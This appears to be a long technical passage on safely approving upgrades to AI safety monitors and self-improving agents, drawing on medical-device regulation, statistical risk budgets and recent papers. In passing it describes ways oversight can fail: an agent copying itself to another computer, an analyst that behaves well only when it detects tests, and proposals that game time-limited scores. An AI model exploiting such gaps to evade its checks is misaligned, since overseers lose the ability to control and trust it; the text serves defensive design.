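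Upgrades can make a mistake in the standard more dangerous. The standard for the water tanks is that the water must never rise above 0.8 metres. Suppose someone mismeasured the tanks and the rim is really at 0.75 metres. The original baseline controller closes the inflow once the water in the left tank passes 0.7 metres, so it would probably never cause a spill. After the core extended its region, the untrusted controller could let the water rise towards 0.8 metres, and it would run over the rim even though every proof was correct.

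emberian's answer is to make the standard as small as possible. Instead of trying to list everything that is good, *svenvs* has one minimum requirement, which is that the operator can always bring the system "home". The untrusted program may rewrite the recovery mechanism, but only with a proof that the new one is no weaker and still meets a deadline. This leaves people with a much shorter definition to check, though they still have to get it right. If "home" meant only that the agent's program had stopped, an agent that had already copied itself to another computer would satisfy it.

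An AI judge of honesty has no written standard to prove an upgrade against, so its designers have to use test results to decide whether to accept the upgrade.

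## Upgrading the core on test results: how small losses add up

Even when nobody can write down the standard a core should meet, a gate can still compare a new core with an old one. It runs both on cases with known answers and accepts the new core if it does no worse. Each comparison can miss a small loss, however, and if the gate always compares a new core with the version just before it, the next core only has to match the weakened one, so the losses can add up.

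### Ten upgrades that lose a point each

In this invented example, a company uses an AI judge to look for faults in an agent's code, and the judge catches 95% of planted faults. The company regularly retrains the judge to make it faster. For each upgrade, the gate tests the old and new versions on 1,000 new faults each. It rejects the new version if its score is lower by more than chance would easily explain (a one-sided test at the 5% level). Suppose every new version really is one percentage point worse than the one before.

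In the first comparison, the old version should catch about 950 faults and the new one about 940. Luck typically moves this difference by about 10 faults in either direction, so the gate can't rule out chance unless the new version trails by about 17 or more. That happens about one time in four. The rest of the time, the gate accepts the worse judge.

A rejection only delays the company, which trains another version and tries again. On average, the company needs about 12 proposals to get ten upgrades accepted. After those ten upgrades, the judge catches 85% of faults, so it misses three times as many as it did at the start.

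The gate does much better if it compares each new version with the original. The version it uses for the comparison is called the reference version.

| New version's true catch rate | Chance of rejection, compared with the previous version | Chance of rejection, compared with the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 94% | 25% | 25% |
| 93% | 23% | 60% |
| 92% | 21% | 86% |
| 91% | 20% | 97% |
| 85% | 16% | Almost 100% |

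Comparing each new version with the original usually catches the loss by the third or fourth upgrade, because it has then grown to three or four points. A company could still get a bad version through by trying often enough. A judge that catches 91% passes the test about 3% of the time, so it would take about 30 attempts on average to get one through.

Larger tests help, but detecting small losses takes very large ones. To catch a one-point loss four times in five, the gate needs roughly 6,400 faults for each version. For a half-point loss, it needs about 25,000.

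Running both versions on the same faults can also help. If the new judge misses ten faults that the old one caught and catches no new ones, the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. But a retrained model usually gets worse on some faults and better on others. It might miss 40 that the old one caught and catch 30 that the old one missed, and that net loss of ten could easily be due to chance.

### The non-inferiority margin

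This gate accepts a version unless the tests show that it is worse, so a weak test makes acceptance more likely. With only 100 faults per version, the gate would miss a fall from 95% to 90% about six times in ten.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The new version passes only if the tests show that any loss is smaller than a stated amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The table compares the two rules when each version is tested on 1,000 faults, the reference version catches 95% of them, and the margin is two percentage points.

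| New version's true catch rate | Chance of acceptance if the gate only looks for a clear drop | Chance of acceptance under a two-point margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 95% | 66% |
| 94% | 75% | 25% |
| 93% | 40% | 5% |
| 92% | 14% | Under 1% |

The margin makes bad upgrades much less likely to pass, but it also rejects a third of the versions that are just as good as the old one.

Testing on more faults doesn't stop erosion if each version is compared only with the previous one. It makes small losses easier to approve, because the results can show that they are within the margin. With 10,000 faults per version, a judge that is one point worse than the previous version passes 93% of the time. Ten upgrades could make the judge almost 20 points worse without the gate making a mistake.

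A margin of zero would prevent this, but the gate could then accept only versions that tests show to be more accurate. It would reject a judge that was equally accurate and twice as fast.

### Six approval policies

Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, these small losses can add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk for software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

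Before 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. That year it proposed letting manufacturers update their software under a procedure agreed in advance, but it gave no specific design. Feng and colleagues compared several designs by simulation. They assumed that a manufacturer could propose any change, including a harmful one, and could look at earlier results before choosing the next proposal.

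They measured accuracy by sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the software identifies, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. For a safety core, the equivalents would be the share of harmful outputs it blocks and the share of harmless outputs it lets through.

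Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable, compared with an earlier version, if it meets two conditions:

- On every measure, it is worse by no more than the margin, which they set at five points.
- On at least one measure, it is better.

They tried six policies:

| Policy | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Approve all | The gate accepts every proposal. |
| Compare with last | The gate accepts a proposal if tests show that it is acceptable compared with the latest approved version. |
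| Compare with first | The gate accepts a proposal if tests show that it is acceptable compared with the original. |
| Error limit | A proposal must be acceptable compared with every approved version, and the gate limits the expected number of bad approvals. |
| Error limit with rewards | The same, but the limit rises when the manufacturer proves an improvement. |
| Never change | The original stays in use. |

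An approval is bad if the new version fails the definition of acceptable against at least one earlier approved version. The error-limit policy allowed an average of 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Spread evenly across the rounds, this allowance gives each bad proposal a little over a 1% chance of approval, compared with 5% for a single test under the simpler policies. Each round's share of the allowance becomes available again once that round drops out of the window.

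The policy with rewards raises the allowance whenever a version is proven to be at least as good as the previous record holder on both measures and better on one. Feng and colleagues rewarded proven improvements rather than approvals because a manufacturer could pile up approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

### Slow decline and fluctuating proposals

In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. This could happen without any bad intent, for example if a manufacturer kept simplifying its software to make it cheaper. If the software starts at 79% on both measures, the first few versions look like this:

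| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the last? | Acceptable compared with the first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 79% | 79% | – | – |
| 1 | 76.5% | 80.25% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 77.75% | 77.75% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 75.25% | 79% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 76.5% | 76.5% | Yes | No |

Every version improves on the previous one in some way. But version 2 is already worse than the original on both measures, and by version 8 both would be down to 74%.

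Feng and colleagues ran this simulation 50 times for 200 rounds each. The gate received 200 new patient results at the start, and the number rose by ten each round. In a second simulation, of 100 rounds, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end. Specificity was almost the same.

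| Policy | Slow decline | Improvement, then fluctuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve all | Useless | 71% |
| Compare with last | 72% | 80% |
| Compare with first | 78% | 75% |
| Error limit | 78% | 80% |
| Error limit with rewards | 78% | 80% |
| Never change | 79% | 70% |

Under slow decline, the gate that compared each upgrade with the last version accepted nearly nine upgrades per run, while the two error-limit policies accepted about one. The policy of never changing did slightly better than those two, because there were no good upgrades to accept. In the second simulation, never changing left the software ten points below the error-limit policies.

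Comparing each proposed upgrade with the first version worked well under slow decline but poorly when the quality of the proposals fluctuated. Once the software had improved well beyond the first version, a version much worse than the current one could still compare well with the first. The gate accepted about 42 upgrades per run, and accuracy rose and fell with the proposals. An old reference version keeps the core from falling far below its starting point but doesn't protect later gains.

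Comparing each proposal with the last version worked well in the second case, probably because the declining proposals were worse on both measures. It failed in the first case because a small gain on one measure was enough to justify a larger loss on the other. A safety core could get worse in the same way if its designers kept accepting slightly more missed attacks in exchange for slightly fewer false alarms, and then made the reverse trade.

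### The price of stricter approval

Stricter checks delay good upgrades. In a third simulation, the manufacturer retrained its model on a growing set of patients, so most proposals were real improvements. After 40 rounds, every policy except the one that never changed the model had reached a sensitivity of about 95%, but at different speeds. Average sensitivity over the whole run was 92% with no checks, 84% when the gate compared each proposal with the last version, and 82.5% under either error limit.

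A fourth simulation had larger improvements, with each proposal four points better than the approved version on both measures. The averages were 79% with no checks, 77% for comparison with the last version, about 75% for the error limits and 68% for never changing. The rewards for proven improvements raised the average by less than half a point.

So temporarily giving up a few points of accuracy protected against a lasting loss. This is usually worthwhile for a safety core, unless the delayed upgrade would repair a serious known fault.

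### Why the gate should compare with every approved version

A rule that lets each version be up to five points worse than the one before it doesn't limit the total loss. If B is five points worse than A, and C is five points worse than B, each step is within the margin but C is ten points worse than A. If each version must be strictly better than the one before it, the latest is better than all earlier versions. That is why Feng and colleagues could compare a possible record holder with the previous record holder alone, but had to compare ordinary upgrades with everything the gate had approved.

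When each new version is compared with every approved version, a measure can fall no more than one margin below its best result so far. If the judge's score rises from 80% to 90% and the margin is five points, the gate shouldn't accept any later version that scores below 85%. The new version must also beat every earlier version on at least one measure, which rules out the slow decline in the table above.

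These extra comparisons don't make a false acceptance more likely. The gate runs them in order, from the oldest reference version to the newest, and stops at the first failure. To be accepted, a version that is unacceptable compared with any one reference has to pass that comparison by luck, and the gate sets how likely this is, however many others it runs. But a good upgrade has more chances to fail by bad luck, which is one reason the stricter policies are slower.

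Milawa needed only Level 1 as a reference version because its comparison had no margin. Test results are never that exact, so a gate that relies on them needs more than one reference version.

All of this requires the operator to keep every approved version in working order, because a stored score can mislead when the test faults change. Suppose the original judge caught 95% of faults when it was new but catches only 80% of the harder faults that the latest agent writes. A new judge that catches 88% of those harder faults scores seven points below the original's stored result, although it is eight points better on the same faults. If the latest faults are easier instead, the gate can accept a worse judge.

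The test cases also have to be new to the core. Feng and colleagues used only patient results collected after the manufacturer had proposed a version, so nobody could have tuned that version to pass them. A designer can do the same by planting the faults after the new core is final.

### When conditions shift

The error-limit policies depend on the ranking of the versions staying about the same. Feng and colleagues tested this over 100 rounds in which every proposal was, on average, worse than the version in use. When accuracy stayed constant, the error-limit policy accepted one upgrade across 50 runs. It did equally well when the accuracy of both versions rose and fell together.

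The policy failed when the two versions rose and fell at opposite times, so that the worse one was sometimes ahead. The gate accepted 0.8 upgrades per run. Sensitivity averaged 69% over the run, against 71% for never changing. It ended at 63%, against 77%, though the final figure depends partly on where in the cycle the simulation stopped.

The gate can only use results from before its decision. A new version that happens to be ahead in those rounds will pass, even if conditions then change and it falls behind. Comparing it with more old versions doesn't help, because every comparison uses the same outdated results. Feng and colleagues say it is hard even to define a mistake here, since an approval that looks bad in one round may look very good in the next. They recommend checking that the ranking is fairly stable before using either error-limit policy.

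A core that guards an improving agent may well break this condition. One judge might be better at finding clumsy back doors and another at finding subtle ones, so their ranking would depend on which agent wrote the code. A gate that tested them on the previous agent's faults could choose the wrong judge for the next agent. The operator can reduce this risk by retesting every approved version on faults from each new agent before deploying that agent. If the ranking keeps changing, the designer shouldn't let an automatic gate choose the core.

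It may also be hard to find out whether the core was right. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for cancer, developed by the company GRAIL, whose results are likely to change what patients and doctors do, so people may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, when a core blocks code from running, nobody sees whether that code would have done harm. Planted faults avoid this problem, but they cover only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

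### Hip implants and long chains of equivalence

Comparison also fails if nobody ever tested the reference version properly. In the US, many medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market. The older device, called the predicate, is the reference version, and it may have reached the market by comparison with a still older device.

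*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh and colleagues, 2013) traced the chain of comparisons behind one implant and found 95 different devices. Citeline's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips* identifies the implant as the ASR hip system, which its manufacturer, DePuy, had recalled. According to a passage quoted in a 2018 joint surgery blog post, also titled *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, many of the older devices used in such comparisons had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and some were no longer in use because of poor results.

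*Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 US patients had received metal-on-metal hip implants, most of them between 2003 and 2010. These implants failed more often than those made of other materials, and one type failed in nearly half of patients within six years.

The hips show a different weakness from erosion, since nobody measured a small loss at each of the 95 links. An equivalence test can only carry over the evidence that the reference version already had, so if it had none, a long chain of successful comparisons adds very little. Rita Redberg, a co-author of the study of the 95 devices, said in a statement from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2013) that many patients and even doctors don't know how many devices are on the market without clinical data on safety and effectiveness.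 A designer should therefore test the first core directly against real or planted faults before using it as a reference.

### Change plans agreed in advance

US law now lets manufacturers change a device after approval without a new application for each change, as long as they follow a predetermined change control plan. The FDA has to approve this plan along with the device. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan for AI software contain three parts:

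- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and installing them
- an assessment of their effects.

FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance recommends testing each modified device against both the original and the last modified version, and assessing the cumulative effect of all the planned changes. If a change fails its tests and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out.

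Comparing each new version with both the original and the last version is much safer than using only the last version, but it still doesn't fully protect improvements. Suppose a program's sensitivity starts at 80%, rises to 90%, and then falls to 86%, 82% and 78% in successive versions. With a five-point margin, all three declining versions would pass, because none is more than five points below the version before it or the original. Feng and colleagues' rule would reject the 82% version, because it is eight points below the best approved version. The FDA leaves the acceptance criteria and statistical tests to each plan, so a manufacturer could add this check.

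The law also limits the kind of chain that lay behind the hip implants. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, when another device seeks approval by equivalence, the FDA may compare it only with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. A company therefore can't make a series of changes under its plan and use the result as a reference for a new product, unless the FDA has cleared the modified device in a later application. The FDA says it needs to understand the device's current performance when it reviews such an application, but it doesn't intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan, so the review might not find a small loss that earlier tests missed.

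The Chinese regulator, the NMPA, uses a different reference. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, when a manufacturer retrains its software on new data, the NMPA compares the new version's performance with that of the last registered version. A statistically significant difference makes the update a major change, which needs a new submission. The manufacturer handles smaller changes itself. The reference stays the same after those changes, so their losses can add up until a test detects them. But the rule treats a difference that isn't statistically significant as a small change, so a manufacturer with a small test set could miss a large loss.

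A change plan is a kind of gate, and regulators generally don't let manufacturers use it to approve changes to the plan itself. The FDA expects a manufacturer to submit revisions to its plan for approval. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, took a similar position in August 2026 in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. According to Al-Faruque's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026), the forum says that revisions will probably need new authorisation, although some countries may allow minor ones without it. The forum also limits planned changes to the software's original purpose. For a safety core, the equivalent would be to let an automatic gate approve a retrained judge, but to require people to approve any change to the margin, the reference versions or the kind of work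 the judge covers.

Feng and colleagues also suggest that, even when the rules don't change, human experts could carry out a full analysis every couple of years while an automatic policy approves quick updates in between. Their error limits apply only to a moving window of rounds, so the total number of bad approvals can keep growing as long as upgrades continue. An automatic policy of this kind that limited errors forever would have to give up much of the benefit of upgrading.

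## Limiting total risk over a long run of upgrades

A gate that lets through only 1% of unsafe upgrades can still be likely to let at least one through over a long run. If developers propose 100 unsafe upgrades over the years, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 500 unsafe upgrades, it is over 99%. If only one proposal in ten is unsafe, reaching these probabilities takes ten times as many proposals. The same arithmetic applies when the core itself approves updates to the agent.

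The error limits that Feng and colleagues tested don't prevent this, because they cover only a moving window of rounds. To limit the risk of the whole run, a designer can set a total risk budget and divide it among the upgrades, using each upgrade's share as its false acceptance rate. The chance of ever accepting an unsafe upgrade then can't exceed the budget.

If the designer knows how many upgrades there will be, each can get an equal share of the risk budget. A 5% budget over 100 upgrades allows 0.05% each. If upgrades may continue forever, the shares have to shrink. One common rule makes them proportional to 1/n² for the nth upgrade. With a 5% budget, the first upgrade gets about 3%, the tenth 0.03% and the hundredth 0.0003%. These shares never add up to more than 5%, but the test for each upgrade keeps getting stricter, so good upgrades also become harder to approve.

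### How strictness blocks good upgrades

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asked whether a gate can keep the sum of its false acceptance rates finite while the expected number of improvements it accepts grows without limit.

Suppose the gate gives each proposal a score and accepts those above a threshold. The scores of safe and unsafe proposals form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and Δ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. If δ is the false acceptance rate and TPR is the share of good upgrades that the gate accepts, the best possible gate achieves

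TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. With δ = 0.01 and Δ = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. To accept only 1% of unsafe proposals, the gate puts its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average score.
2. Safe proposals score one standard deviation higher on average, so the threshold is 1.33 above their centre.
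3. About 9% of safe proposals score higher than that.

| False acceptance rate | Good upgrades accepted, Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9% | 37% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 14% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% | 24% |

For a wide range of overlapping distributions, Scrivens proves that TPR ≤ C × δ^β, where C and β are constants and β is below 1. If δ shrinks in proportion to 1/n^p with p above 1, β can be close enough to 1 for these limits to have a finite sum too. In that case, the expected number of improvements the gate accepts is finite, however long it runs. With Δ = 1 and the 5% budget above, the formula gives a total of roughly half an upgrade.

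The theorem has an exception. If the shares shrink very slowly, for example in proportion to 1/(n ln² n), their total is still finite but the number of accepted improvements can grow without limit, though slowly. Scrivens shows that equal shares are best for any fixed number of proposals, which gives an upper limit for every schedule. The table applies this to a 5% budget, assuming every proposal is a good one.

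| Proposals | Accepted, Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.1 | 10 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 29 | 187 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6 | 440 | 10,000 |

Scrivens's table uses a budget of 1 and allows about 87 acceptances in a million proposals at Δ = 1. That budget is very loose, because if all million proposals were unsafe, there would be a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

### What a better judge buys

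If the scores follow bell curves, a judge with Δ = 1 scores a safe proposal above an unsafe one 76% of the time. This rises to 92% at Δ = 2 and 98% at Δ = 3.

When Duan and colleagues gave judges an alternative update for comparison, the improvement in simulated worlds was equal to raising Δ from about 1 to 2.2. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, a gate could then accept about 45% of good upgrades instead of 9%. The improvement on customer-service records was smaller and would raise that share only from about 5% to 16%.

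For a fixed judge, Δ may fall as the agent gets better at making unsafe work look safe. Suppose the operator sets the threshold for a 1% false acceptance rate when Δ is 3, and Δ then falls to 2. If the operator doesn't notice, the gate still accepts 75% of good upgrades but now accepts 9% of unsafe ones, nine times what the risk budget assumes. If the operator measures the change on planted faults and raises the threshold, the false acceptance rate returns to 1%, but the gate accepts only 37% of good upgrades.

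If the operator keeps the risk constant, a fixed judge that falls behind will refuse improvements that a better judge could accept. But replacing the judge also uses some of the risk budget. If the operator accepts a worse judge, the false acceptance rates planned for later upgrades will be wrong as well.

Scrivens's main theorem assumes that the two score distributions stay the same. An extension allows them to change if there is some limit on how well the gate can tell them apart and the false acceptance rates shrink fast enough. A designer can't find that limit by testing only the first version of a system. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two agents that look identical in every measurement at the start and have the same first successor. After that, one has a chance of improving further, but the other never improves again.

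### More tests for later upgrades

Under the same assumption, a gate that tests each proposal can limit total risk by running more tests on later ones, because Δ grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests. To accept half of all good upgrades, the gate needs a Δ of 2.3 at a false acceptance rate of 1%, and 4.8 at one in a million. Cutting this rate ten-thousandfold therefore takes only about four times as many tests.

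Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, built a gate on this principle. Their AI analysts examine data and make decisions such as whether a generic drug is equivalent to the original. The standard is that an analyst may wrongly claim equivalence in at most 5% of cases where there is none. The lifetime risk budget is 0.5%, and each update gets a share that shrinks with 1/n². For every update, the gate works as follows:

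1. It freezes the new version.
2. It simulates new datasets in which the drugs are not equivalent, covering scenarios such as small studies or many dropouts.
3. It runs the new version and a fixed standard analysis on them.
4. It calculates an upper limit on the new version's error rate in each scenario, at the confidence level that the update's share requires.
5. It deploys the version only if every limit is below 4.52%, which leaves room for the gate's own mistakes.

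Sun and colleagues prove that the chance of ever deploying a version with a true error rate above 4.52% in a tested scenario stays within the budget, regardless of how anyone chooses the updates. They also prove that clearly good updates pass with high probability if the number of datasets grows with the logarithm of the update's position in the sequence. For an update with a true error rate of 2.5%, their formula gives about 6,100 datasets per scenario for the first update, 14,400 for the hundredth and 22,700 for the ten-thousandth.

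They compared this gate with several others in two settings, the drug studies and an analyst that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs.

| Gate | Drug-study runs that deployed a version above 5% | Shopping-app runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 60% |
| Accept if the analyst finds more real effects | 100% | 95% |
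| Same fixed test cases every time | 20% | 0% |
| New simulated cases and a lifetime budget | 0% | 0% |

The second gate did badly because an analyst can find more real effects by making more claims, including false ones. A gate on a safety core could fail in the same way if it rewarded speed or helpfulness without checking the safety standard separately.

The budgeted gate still allowed progress. Its final versions had 82% of an ideal gate's power (the chance of detecting a real effect) in the drug studies and 96% in the shopping app. In one run, the model proposed checking the shopping data every day, which raised the error rate to 17%. After the gate rejected the proposal, the model designed a stricter rule for early launches, and the final version's error rate was 4.3%.

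The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. In 24 of 690 other drug-study scenarios, deployed versions had rates above 5%, the highest being 5.8%. The proof also assumes that the analyst can't tell simulated studies from real ones, and an analyst that could might behave well only during tests. A drug that has no effect is much easier to simulate than a dishonest report that nobody has thought of, so the method suits statistical errors better than open-ended judgements.

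Sun and colleagues also found a way to avoid spending the budget on some changes. The analyst can be restricted to a fixed set of calculations, which acts as a limit check on the model. The gate can then test a rule that claims an effect whenever any one of the calculations does. If that rule is safe, so is any model that chooses among the calculations, and developers can replace the model without another test.

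### A ball of changes certified safe

Another way to avoid the trade-off is a gate with no false acceptances at all. Proof against a written standard achieves this, and Scrivens proposes a simpler version for neural networks that control physical systems:

1. Engineers run a trusted controller through a fixed list of situations and measure its margin, which is the closest it comes to an obstacle.
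2. They find a number L that limits how far the system's path can shift for each unit of change in the controller's parameters.
3. The gate accepts any new controller whose parameters differ from the trusted one's by less than the margin divided by L.

The gate accepts only controllers inside a ball around the trusted one. None of them can shift the path far enough to hit an obstacle in the listed situations, so accepting them uses none of the risk budget. The gate only has to measure a distance, which took 0.01 milliseconds in one test, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation.

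*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) compared the ball with 18 gates that learned from labelled examples which changes were safe. The test system was a small network with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot around three obstacles. None of the learned gates met both conditions. One accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones, and another rejected everything after step 42. The ball accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe.

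The comparison is biased toward the ball, which was tested on changes about 30 times smaller than those given to the learned gates. When the changes were as large as theirs, it accepted none. The 500 changes it did accept all lay close to the starting controller, so they don't amount to 500 steps of progress. In a separate test, Scrivens searched a ball for the best controller and improved performance by about 3%.

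The learned gates also had very little information. In three further simulated robots, Δ was between 0.06 and 0.09, so the gates could hardly have done better than guessing. They didn't tighten their thresholds over time, so their total risk was bound to keep growing. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about how a gate with better information and a shrinking error rate would perform.

The system can move further by chaining balls. When it reaches the edge of one, engineers check the new controller fully, measure its margin and draw a new ball around it. In the example Scrivens shows in detail, chaining ten balls improved a simulated robot arm's reward from about −12 to −9, with no unsafe changes accepted. With obstacles added, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and progress almost stopped. In one of five runs with obstacles, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks. This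 could not have happened if the margin and L were both correct, so at least one of the estimates must have been wrong.

L is harder to find for larger models. Scrivens proves values of L for networks of up to 17,408 parameters but estimates them for language models. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, 158 of 200 small training steps stayed inside the ball and were approved. The other 42 needed a full check with ten harmful prompts, and all of them passed. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 full checks failed, and the final model did not meet the safety standard. With a proven formula for L, a ball for a model of this size would hold only about two training steps.

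The method also needs a way to measure the distance to the safety boundary. A robot's distance from an obstacle is easy to measure. For the language model GPT-2, Scrivens used how well the model predicts text, which is weak evidence of whether it is harmful. Nobody knows how to measure how far a judge of honesty is from becoming dishonest, so this kind of ball can't yet certify small changes to such a judge.

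### Budgets in working systems

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, measured the practical drawbacks of a strict budget. Their agents improved by editing their own prompts, memory and workflow, while the language model stayed the same. Each gate had five 30-round runs on each of six combinations of model and task. Two of the gates, SGM-B and SGM-H, limited the chance of accepting even one bad change in the whole run.

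| Gate | Average gain in score | Accepted updates that were no improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept any higher score | 23.6 points | 46% |
| SGM-B | 0 points | None accepted |
| SGM-H | 2.8 points | 0% |
| PACE, which limits the risk of each update separately | 22.4 points | 1% |
| TRUST, which limits the share of bad updates | 24.8 points | 3% |

SGM-H accepted only three updates across all 30 runs. Gao and colleagues' TRUST gate limits the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. Each acceptance allows a little more risk in later rounds, so the gate doesn't have to keep getting stricter.

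For a safety core, a limit on the share of bad updates is much weaker than a limit on their total. TRUST limited the share to 30%, which would allow an average of up to 30 bad updates among 100 accepted ones. It also didn't count a loss of less than ten percentage points as bad, so small losses could add up. The observed share was far below 30%, but a single bad update to a core can cause an accident. A limit on the share suits an untrusted component better, because the core is there to catch its mistakes.

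PACE did well in this comparison because 30 rounds are few enough for separate limits to work. *PACE* (2026) reports that its gate accepted no false improvements across a range of settings, while a rule that accepted any higher score was wrong 33% to 53% of the time. But the gate's risk still adds up over a longer run, as described at the start of this section.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, an agent with a total budget for changes to its prompts and working rules. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and accepts the new one only if a cautious estimate shows no more than a tiny loss. It also subtracts an allowance for the effect a change can have on the agent's future work. The k-th update that uses some of the budget gets a share proportional to 1/(k log²(k+1)). This is the slow kind of schedule that Scrivens's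 theorem exempts. Sengupta notes that an obvious way of scaling it would have used 169% of the budget, so designers should add up the whole schedule before relying on it.

In Sengupta's tests on 52 programming tasks, this gate accepted no changes. The run that used it solved 36 tasks and the control solved 29, although both agents had the same configuration. Chance alone can therefore change the result by seven tasks, more than the five-task gain Sengupta reports for the full system. When scores vary this much, a cautious gate needs many more tasks to detect a small improvement.

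Each round of the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with seven minutes for the other controllers combined, so Sengupta switched it off in the full system. Sengupta calls it an "open conjecture" whether the guarantee still holds when an agent generates its own proposals and data. SEA therefore shows how to keep a risk budget, but its results don't show that an agent can improve under one.

### Scores that rise while the core gets worse

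A risk budget counts the gate's mistakes, so it doesn't help if the gate measures the wrong thing. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) begins by proving that, if proposals can be arbitrary programs, no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on its own code, then does the task badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong.

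No gate, even a randomized one, can guarantee an error rate of at most one in three on every proposal. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to write a program on which it errs more often than that, but such a program still exists. The theorem allows gates that refuse some good upgrades, such as gates that require proofs, and it doesn't cover gates that consult a person.

The problem disappears if the gate tests a limited number of proposals, each for a limited time, and counts only what they do within that time. The self-referring program then can't finish in time, because running the gate takes longer than the limit. But the guarantee covers only the score measured within the limit, and Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise at every upgrade while real performance falls.

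The table follows their construction for ten tasks. Each new version takes two tasks that the previous version solved slowly, solves one quickly, and fails the other.

| Version | Solved within the limit | Solved, but too slowly | Failed | Score the gate sees | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
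| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate makes no mistakes by its own standard, so none of these upgrades uses any of the risk budget. Comparing each version with the original doesn't help either, because every version beats the original on the score the gate measures. The example doesn't depend on a proposer trying to cheat.

A safety core could lose quality this way if its gate gave an AI judge one minute per test case, but the judge could spend an hour on a difficult case in service. Upgrades might make the judge better at finding obvious faults quickly but worse at finding subtle faults that take longer. Moser and colleagues recommend a short limit for routine approvals and occasional tests with a much longer one. An operator who does this should also keep the old versions, because the longer test may show that several approved upgrades have to be undone. It is still an open question how fast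 the true score could fall between the longer tests if the proposer adapts to their timing.

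## Which parts of self-improving AI agents have been kept fixed

Some AI agents already improve by rewriting their own code. Their designers have had to decide which parts the agent may rewrite, which parts only people may change, and which parts nobody should change.

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is the oldest and most permissive design. It is a theoretical program that may rewrite any of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite serves its goal better than carrying on unchanged. This includes the part that searches for proofs, so the machine can replace its own check on rewrites. People supply only the starting goal and axioms.

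Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, which would change itself only after proving that the change helps, because such proofs are rarely possible for AI systems. For example, a tool for running tests might help one language model and confuse another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with a test.

### Agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent and keeps its underlying language model fixed. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, and that agent edits its own code. The software tests the new version on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the first agent.

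The agents in Zhang and colleagues' study could rewrite their own prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model, the benchmark or the procedure that picks agents from the archive. The researchers kept that procedure fixed to save computing time, not for safety, and they suggest letting later versions edit it. They also suggest exploring a part that no version can modify, which could evaluate the rest and halt it.

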